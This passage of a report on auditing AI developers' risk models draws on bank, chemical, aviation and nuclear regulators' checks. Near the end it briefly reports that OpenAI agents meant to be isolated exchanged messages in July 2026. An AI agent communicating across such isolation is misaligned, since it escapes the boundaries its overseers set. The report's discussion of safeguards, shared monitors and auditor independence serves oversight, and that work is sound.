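The 72.5% floor would not suit AI. In the cyberattack example, there would be 2 successful attacks a year with no safeguards, so the developer's estimate could not go below 1.45. Good safeguards might reduce the figure to 0.2, and a developer that could not get credit for the full reduction would have less reason to build them. There is also no agreed standard formula for AI risk to apply the percentage to. An auditor could instead set a floor for each claim. For example, a developer might have to assume that a second safeguard fails at least half the time until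 it has tested that safeguard on attacks that got past the first one.

### Supervisors who look inside the models

Between 2016 and 2021, European Central Bank (ECB) staff and contractors carried out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 banks. The ECB reported more than 5,800 findings, and its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%.

Supervisors had already approved these models, so this is strong evidence that on-site reviews find problems that earlier checks missed. It doesn't show that the banks had understated their risk by 12%, because supervisors often add a margin when a bank's data are poor, whether or not the original estimate was too low. For AI, the number of findings may be the more useful result. An auditor who spends weeks examining a developer's first risk model and finds only two or three problems probably hasn't looked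 hard enough.

#### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The US Federal Reserve keeps its own models for banks, roughly as the NRC does for reactors. Each year it designs a hypothetical severe recession, collects detailed data from the largest banks, and projects each bank's losses. The projection helps set the bank's capital requirement. The largest banks also run their own stress tests, but a bank can't lower its requirement by reporting a smaller loss from them.

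The stress test covers only the dangers in its scenario. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's severe scenario kept short-term interest rates near zero. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank had not been above the size threshold long enough to be tested, but passing that test would not have shown whether it could withstand rising rates.

Banks have also complained that they can't see how the Federal Reserve's models work, and banking groups sued over this in December 2024. The Federal Reserve had kept many details confidential, partly because it feared that banks would copy its models and then all miss the same risks. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and scenarios and invite comments on them.

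An AI auditor with a reference model faces the same choice about whether to publish it. If the auditor publishes the model, outsiders can find its mistakes, but developers can concentrate on the paths it contains and neglect the rest. The auditor could publish the model's structure and the reasons for its numbers but keep some test scenarios private. The Federal Reserve's approach also depends on data that banks must supply in a standard format, which no AI developer has to do yet.

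#### Weaker guidance on model risk

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should check their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An auditor can check whether the people who review an AI developer's risk model internally meet the same three conditions.

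The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems.

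The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, from what it counts as a model. This exclusion would be a mistake in an AI audit, because a developer's risk model may be only a few probabilities multiplied in a spreadsheet, and one wrong number could still lead the developer to release a dangerous system. JPMorgan's error, which halved its measure of volatility, was also in a spreadsheet.

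The guidance is more helpful on timing. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank can't wait, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer that wants to release a system before an audit is complete could similarly start with a small group of users.

### Chemicals: a review of 15 analyses

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed. About 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion injured 40 people and set fire to 20 tanks, but nobody died. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) notes that before the accident people had expected an overflow to cause, at worst, a fire inside the wall around the tank, and had left an explosion out of their analysis.

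Operators of similar sites then sent the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, their own analyses of the risk of overfilling. They used a method called layers of protection analysis, which works much like the cyberattack example:

1. Estimate how often something happens that could make a tank overflow, such as a worker opening the wrong valve.
2. Multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails.
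3. Multiply by the chance that the vapour ignites, that someone is nearby, and that they die.
4. Compare the result with a target. If it is too high, the gap shows how reliable an extra safeguard has to be.

HSE gave 15 of these analyses to its research laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven in detail and tabulates the numbers from all 15.

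#### The errors that recurred

The most common problem was that analysts copied numbers from tables in the industry standard without showing that they applied to the site. None of the 15 analyses explained how the analysts had found the events that could start an overflow, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether any were missing. Only one tested how much the result would change if an input were wrong. The detailed reviews also found mistakes with large effects.

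| Mistake | Example | Effect on that number |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for equipment that is not there | Company B counted two leak detectors, one for liquid and one for vapour, that it might install later | Chance of missing a spill fell from 0.75 to 0.019 |
| Confused units | Company F entered a valve's failure rate per delivery as a rate per year | About 120 times too low |
| Inconsistent period | Company E said it tested a level gauge yearly but calculated with a monthly test | About 12 times too low |
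| Credit for general precautions | Company G counted staff training and its fire alarm and emergency procedures | 10 times lower |
| Counting one fact twice | Company A used low staffing to reduce both the chance that someone is nearby and the chance that they die | Up to 10 times too low |

Across the 15 analyses, the total estimated frequency of events that would start an overflow also ranged from about once in 4,000 years to nearly 12 times a year, a 50,000-fold difference. The number of deliveries explains only a factor of about 14, since the site with the highest figure had 192 a year and the site with the lowest had 14. The analysts with the lowest figure had also split each event into several small human errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which Chambers and colleagues thought made the result unrealistically low. A common test case would have exposed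 such differences in method before anyone used the methods on a real site.

#### Safeguards that shared a part

Chambers and colleagues write that "many" of the analyses failed to show that the safeguards were independent, but give no total. In five of the seven detailed reviews, they note equipment or staff that two or more safeguards shared, or appeared to share. At Companies B and C, two safeguards used the same electronic controller. At Company E, one operator apparently had to respond to both the ordinary alarm and the backup alarm.

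Company E gave the ordinary alarm a failure probability of 0.1 and the backup 0.085, and multiplied them to get 0.0085. The reviewers said the company should have counted only one of the alarms, because an operator who misses the first may well miss the second. That leaves a failure probability of 0.1, about 12 times higher. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted two monitors as separate safeguards when both send their alerts to the same person.

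The industry standard already contained a rule that limits such errors. Unless an ordinary control system meets the standard's safety requirements, a company can't claim that it fails less than one time in ten when needed, however good the calculation. Several of the analyses broke this rule. This limit is a better precedent for AI than the banks' output floor, because it restricts the credit for one unproven safeguard and still lets a company claim more by meeting a stricter standard.

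#### What the corrections changed

For Company B, the reviewers replaced several inputs with more realistic ones, which raised the estimated frequency of a fatal accident about 21-fold, from 0.38 to 8 per thousand years. A new shut-off system would then be allowed to fail at most once in 8,000 uses, rather than once in about 380. But the reviewers also suspected that the company had overestimated how often its staff make mistakes, so their higher figure was not a best estimate either.

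Company F had concluded that it needed no extra protection. The reviewers thought corrections could reverse this conclusion, and the company later decided to install a new safety system. In most cases, though, the analysts had reached a sensible conclusion despite the errors. Eleven of the 15 analyses already recommended a more reliable system. Similarly, METR's reviews of Anthropic accepted the conclusion but found that the argument didn't establish it.

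The reviewers worked only from documents, accepted the companies' facts without checking them, and warned that some of their own comments might be wrong. Their tables contain at least one error, a probability of 10 where the company had used 1, but it does not affect their later results.

In Britain, the later *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* includes detailed guidance on how to apply the method to an overflowing tank. An AI regulator could cheaply copy the fuel-tank exercise by choosing one scenario, such as theft of a model's weights, collecting every developer's analysis of it, and publishing the common errors without naming the companies. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are only a few leading AI developers and their systems and safeguards are easy to recognise. The sample would also be less informative, because fuel tanks overflow in much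 the same way everywhere, while AI developers may all have missed the same path to harm.

### Aviation: the 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier versions. In some conditions, MCAS automatically pushed the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the plane had two. On two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, false readings from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

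In its safety assessment, Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, but assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with the usual controls. It therefore classed the failure, in normal flight, as "major", well below "catastrophic". US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours but a catastrophic one only once in a billion, and it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. The assumption about pilots therefore also made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor. When pilots did not respond as assumed, there was no second sensor to guard against a faulty reading.

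#### What the official reviews found

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the plane's tail surface as MCAS would. But it had not simulated a false sensor reading, which also sets off other warnings, including a shaking control column and messages about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents faced all of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

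Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had had evidence against this assumption for years. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might have noticed, but it had delegated much of the work. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, because the agency doesn't have enough specialists to check everything. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess it independently. Boeing had never presented MCAS as one complete function in the documents it gave the agency. The panel also found signs that Boeing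 had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's checks.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation as a model for AI and praises its standards for documenting software and having third parties validate it. Those standards are valuable, but they would not have prevented these accidents by themselves, because MCAS did what its specification required and the mistake was in the assumption behind the specification.

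#### Limits on delegation

In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating the review of a system's safety assessment to a manufacturer until the agency itself has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they detect a problem.

The FAA still delegates other work. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 planes, which involves checking each finished plane rather than the design. Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so the agency can compare the planes Boeing approves with those it inspects itself. An AI auditor who can't run every test could split the tests with the developer in a similar way, ideally without the developer knowing in advance which ones the auditor will run.

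An AI auditor also has to delegate, since the developer's staff know the system best and often have to run the tests. The 737 MAX suggests which judgements the auditor should keep:

- **How severe a failure would be,** because this decides how much evidence the developer has to provide.
- **How people will respond.** If a developer assumes that staff will notice an attack and suspend the account, the auditor should test this when the staff are also handling hundreds of false alarms.
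- **Whether a change needs a new assessment.** During development, Boeing made MCAS able to move the tail surface about four times as far as first planned. An AI developer might likewise give a system access to more tools after assessing it.

The rule against single failures would also be useful, because an auditor can apply it without any probabilities. In the cyberattack example, an exempt account alone is enough to get past the safeguards, so the design would break the rule. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation, combine fixed requirements like this with probability estimates.

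But the rule works less well inside an AI model. Engineers can install a second sensor with its own wiring and show that a fault in one doesn't affect the other, but nobody can yet show this for two behaviours that the same model learned in training. Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft, as they did worldwide with the 737 MAX, which stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States. A developer can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

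## How far the check itself can be relied on

After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators examined the FAA's checks as well as Boeing's design. Anyone who relies on an audit of an AI developer's risk model should examine the audit in the same way. The auditor may have adjusted the reference model until it agreed with the developer's, or both models may leave out the same danger. The auditor may also have had reasons to avoid reporting a bad result, and another auditor might have reached a different answer.

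### Independence lost through tuning

Each time an auditor changes a reference model to match a developer's, the two models agree more closely, whether or not the change was right. In June 2002, Johnson's panel wanted an independent review of operators' models for this reason. Without one, a mistake in an operator's model could become the standard that an inspection notebook had to meet. The panel added that staff were already getting many of their safety insights from operators' models and summaries that the NRC had not reviewed in detail.

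Four months later, a member of the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety raised a similar question, asking whether the SPAR results were converging on the operators' (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 496th Meeting*, 2002). Patrick O'Reilly, who led the development of the SPAR models, replied that in some cases staff could reproduce an operator's results exactly. The member asked why the NRC didn't just use the operator's model. O'Reilly answered that operators' models had not been thoroughly reviewed and varied in quality from plant to plant. He also agreed with the chairman that the NRC might sometimes disagree with an operator.

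Reference models need benchmarking because an unchecked one may not describe the real plant. O'Reilly told the same meeting that users should treat a SPAR model with "very great caution" until staff had finished checking it, especially against the operator's model. By then the NRC had produced 65 of 72 planned models and checked 41 of them on site. Johnson's panel also saw benchmarking as the way to ensure that the notebooks reflected each plant's own equipment, connections and working practices.

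These positions are compatible if the auditor separates facts from judgements. The auditor should correct the reference model when the developer shows that a filter exists or covers a certain product. But without evidence, the auditor shouldn't copy the developer's view of how often the filter fails or which attacks are plausible. The earlier example, in which two models gave equal totals for different reasons, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the auditor makes three changes to the reference model, one after another.

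| Change to the reference model | Reference model, attacks a year | Developer's model, attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Use the filter's measured miss rate of 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Drop stolen passwords, because the developer's model has none | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Copy the developer's figure for misuse of exempt accounts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the change to the filter's miss rate is supported by evidence, and it makes the models disagree. The other two changes restore the agreement by removing what the auditor had noticed independently. The auditor should keep a copy of the reference model from before the comparison, record the evidence for each later change, and publish the results of both versions so that others can detect unsupported changes like these.

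An audit report should also name the model behind each figure. In 2002, NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that analysts rating a fault typically used the NRC's own SPAR models but could use the operator's PRA. A reader who assumed that every rating came from the NRC's models would have overestimated the ratings' independence from the operator.

### How far analysts disagree

A single audit can't show whether another competent team would have reached the same answer. A European project called ASSURANCE tested this between 1998 and 2001 by asking seven teams to assess the same ammonia store. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the plant once and could ask its staff questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002)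 compares the teams' results for 11 possible accidents.

Six of the teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The organisers then gave them the same values for inputs such as pipe length and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for four of the accidents.

| Accident | At first | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
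| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, most of the disagreement was about boundary conditions. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others had assumed constant use. For the truck's unloading arm, one team added three causes of failure for which it had no data, and its result depended mostly on its guesses about them. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its figure more than 600-fold.

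Lauridsen and colleagues write that using the same inputs reduced the differences between estimates to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their table, the estimates for four of the 11 accidents still differed by more than a factor of 100.

The teams also interpreted terms differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall still held it, and one that 40% of the roof had failed. In still weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. An AI auditor and a developer could disagree just as much about what counts as a "successful attack".

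These differences would matter to a planner deciding where to allow houses. One team calculated that a resident's yearly risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 within an average radius of 125 metres, while another calculated a radius of 1,310 metres. But all the teams found that the risk of accidents with many deaths, calculated for an invented and deliberately dense population, exceeded the Dutch limit, so the differences would not have changed a decision based on that limit.

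The teams agreed much better on which accidents were most likely. Of the six teams that estimated frequencies, four put the ship's unloading arm first, and all six put the truck's tank at or near the bottom. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident required. It put the ship's arm among the least likely accidents and the truck's tank among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that you can't tell much about risk by counting barriers unless you also judge how good each one is. An auditor should therefore be wary of a developer that cites only the number of its safeguards.

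The results suggest that, in an AI audit, the ranking of the paths is more reliable than the total, and that an auditor's stated uncertainty is too small. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

ASSURANCE may exaggerate how much analysts disagree in normal work, because its teams had little contact with plant staff. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of risk tools, found that results differed by about a factor of ten, considerably less than in earlier exercises. The results differed more where the official handbooks described the method poorly.

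#### The same number, different ratings

Officials can disagree even when they all have the same risk estimate. *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026) describes a "noise audit" at the NRC, where noise means unwanted differences between decisions that should be the same. Thirteen experienced officials each rated five equipment faults from green to red. They worked alone from identical files that included the NRC's calculated risk.

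In the two low-risk cases, 42% and 50% of the officials chose white instead of green, so two officials picked at random would have agreed only about half the time. Over all five cases, about 36% of the ratings differed from the rating an expert on NRC procedure considered appropriate, with 20.7% too severe and 15.5% too lenient. Ten of the officials also decided what kind of inspection should follow five incidents, and almost 96% of those decisions matched the expert's.

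The study was small and relied on one expert. The officials couldn't ask the operator for more information, and in practice a panel discusses each rating before deciding. Some variation can also be useful. One official described how going against the recommended type of inspection on a hunch led to critical information. The researchers recommend that officials form their own judgements before the group meets. Members of an AI audit team could do this with almost no extra work, and publish how far their first judgements differed.

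The NRC has since tried to make some decisions more consistent. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that new numerical thresholds and screening questions took effect on May 18. They mainly help inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor, a step before the colour rating, so officials may still disagree about the rating.

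### Dangers that both models leave out

Several analysts can agree because they have all missed the same thing, and sometimes only an accident reveals it. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami flooded them about 50 minutes later, and three reactor cores were damaged. *When Model Meets Reality* (Ma, 2013) traced the three accidents through a SPAR model of a similar American reactor. It was one of the few SPAR models that go past core damage to the release of radioactive material.

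The model contained the main sequence of events, from the loss of outside power and the generators to core damage and the failure of the containment. It also distinguished Unit 1, which lost its cooling almost immediately, from Units 2 and 3, where backup cooling kept working for about 70 and 36 hours. But Ma found several gaps:

- The model left out hydrogen explosions. The one at Unit 1 also hampered efforts to restore power and opened a panel in Unit 2's building.
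- It did not include the effect of venting the containment on the amount of radioactive material released.
- It ignored how an accident at one reactor affects the timing at its neighbours. It classed all three releases as early, but people had already left the area because of Unit 1 before Units 2 and 3 released much.

Ma also had to treat the tsunami as part of a severe earthquake, so the model reaches the right outcome through the wrong cause. An operator that relied on such a model might protect its generators against shaking but leave them where water could reach them.

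Ma concludes that the model is robust and could describe a real accident reasonably well. This is fair as far as the sequence of events goes, but Ma chose the path through the model knowing what had happened, and does not report how probable the path was according to the model. A model can include the right path but give it a probability so low that nobody acts on it. An AI auditor who tests two models against a real incident should therefore use the versions from before the incident and compare the estimated frequency as well as the path.

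AI risk models can have the same gap as risk models of neighbouring reactors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages. If the developer and the auditor both estimate risk one agent at a time, they will both miss what agents can do together, and comparing their models will not reveal the omission.

Two models can also share an error because they use the same method of calculation. At the advisory committee's meeting in 2002, the chairman described a firm's demonstration of software that solved fault trees exactly, without the usual approximations. For a cooling-water system with four parallel trains, it gave a failure probability 35 to 40 times higher than the older method. Another member called this "not believable", and the chairman suspected that the firm had picked an impressive example. Even so, it takes little effort for an auditor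 to recalculate a few important results with different software.

### Whether the auditor can afford to disagree

Johnson's panel pointed out that any assessment tool will sometimes overrate a problem and sometimes underrate one, and that nobody can reduce both errors to zero. An auditor's incentives affect how often each error happens. Suppose one AI system in five is too dangerous to release, and an auditor passes 95% of the safe ones. If the auditor also rejects 80% of the dangerous ones, about 5% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If the auditor rejects only 20% of the dangerous ones for fear of losing work, about 17% of the systems that pass are dangerous, which is hardly better than the 20% without an audit.

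Every arrangement gives the auditor something to lose.

| Who does the audit | What the auditor could lose | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that the developer hires | The next contract | A regulator chooses the firm and fixes its fee and term |
| A nonprofit that takes no payment | Access to the developer's systems | A legal right of access |
| A regulator's own staff | Political support, or credibility if they approved the system earlier | Published reasons and outside oversight |
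| The developer's staff, acting for a regulator | Their jobs or promotions | The regulator keeps the most important judgements |

The practical argument for developer-paid audits is that the company creating the risk bears the cost, and that audits can begin before a government has hired its own specialists. The developer can pay without choosing the auditor, for example through a fee to a regulator that assigns auditors. This removes much of the pressure to please the developer, although the auditor would still depend on its cooperation. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, has to rely heavily on developers' good faith.

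Regulators' staff don't depend on the company for their income, and they can often impose their decisions. But they may be reluctant to find fault with something their own agency has licensed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues in *Nuclear Risk Assessments and Regulatory Bias* that this reluctance explains why the NRC and Japan's regulator assessed the Fukushima reactors differently using essentially the same data. The group claims that the NRC fills gaps in the data with "rosy forecasts" for American reactors, which it regulates, but had no reason to do so for Japanese ones.

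A difference between two regulators is weak evidence of their motives. In the disputes over Robinson and Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC's risk estimates were also well above the operators'. That doesn't settle the question, because both sides' estimates could have been too low.

The same concern applies to research on a regulator's methods. Ma worked at the laboratory that develops the SPAR models, and the NRC sponsored the comparison with Fukushima. The NRC also funded the noise audit, which one of its employees had proposed. That study concludes that the agency's oversight programme supports reliable and objective decisions, although more than a third of the ratings differed from the expert's. Both papers report their unfavourable results, so readers can check the conclusions against them.

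#### Who checks the auditors

The NRC has several ways of exposing its own mistakes. The advisory committee questions staff in public, and the Inspector General examines the agency's work, as it did with the decision to keep SPAR. Employees can also object formally, as Troy Pruett did over the inspection notebooks. The agency chose one of the three members of Johnson's panel from a list he had supplied. The panel marked its report for internal use only, but the NRC has since made it public. In August 2026, the agency invited public comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which covers how staff should review risk assessments.

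AI auditors' own work is subject to few safeguards, but a small audit organisation could still publish its methods, ask a second auditor to repeat part of its work, and give its staff an outside contact to whom they can report pressure. It should also announce each audit at the start, so that people notice if a developer blocks publication.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give readers enough information to judge the audit without having to trust the auditor:

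- **Access:** what the auditor saw, what the developer refused, and which facts the auditor took on trust. An AI Assurance Level can summarise this but can't replace the list.
- **Scope:** the harms, versions, products, users and period that the audit covers, what it leaves out, and which changes would make it out of date.
- **Interests:** who chose and paid the auditor, what other work it does for the developer, and who could edit or block the report.
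- **Changes to the reference model:** the result before the auditor saw the developer's analysis, the result afterwards, and the evidence for each change.
- **Disagreement among the auditors:** each person's judgement before the team discussed it, and any dissent that remained.
- **Unresolved discrepancies:** both sides' values and reasons, and whether the choice between them affects the decision.
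- **Evidence that would change the verdict:** a result specific enough that someone else could check whether it has occurred.

In the ransomware case, the auditor would report that the developer had not shown that the damage was below its limit. The auditor could add that the verdict would change if longer monitoring showed fewer than 128 attempts a year, or if new tests showed that the safeguards let through less than 4% of attempts.
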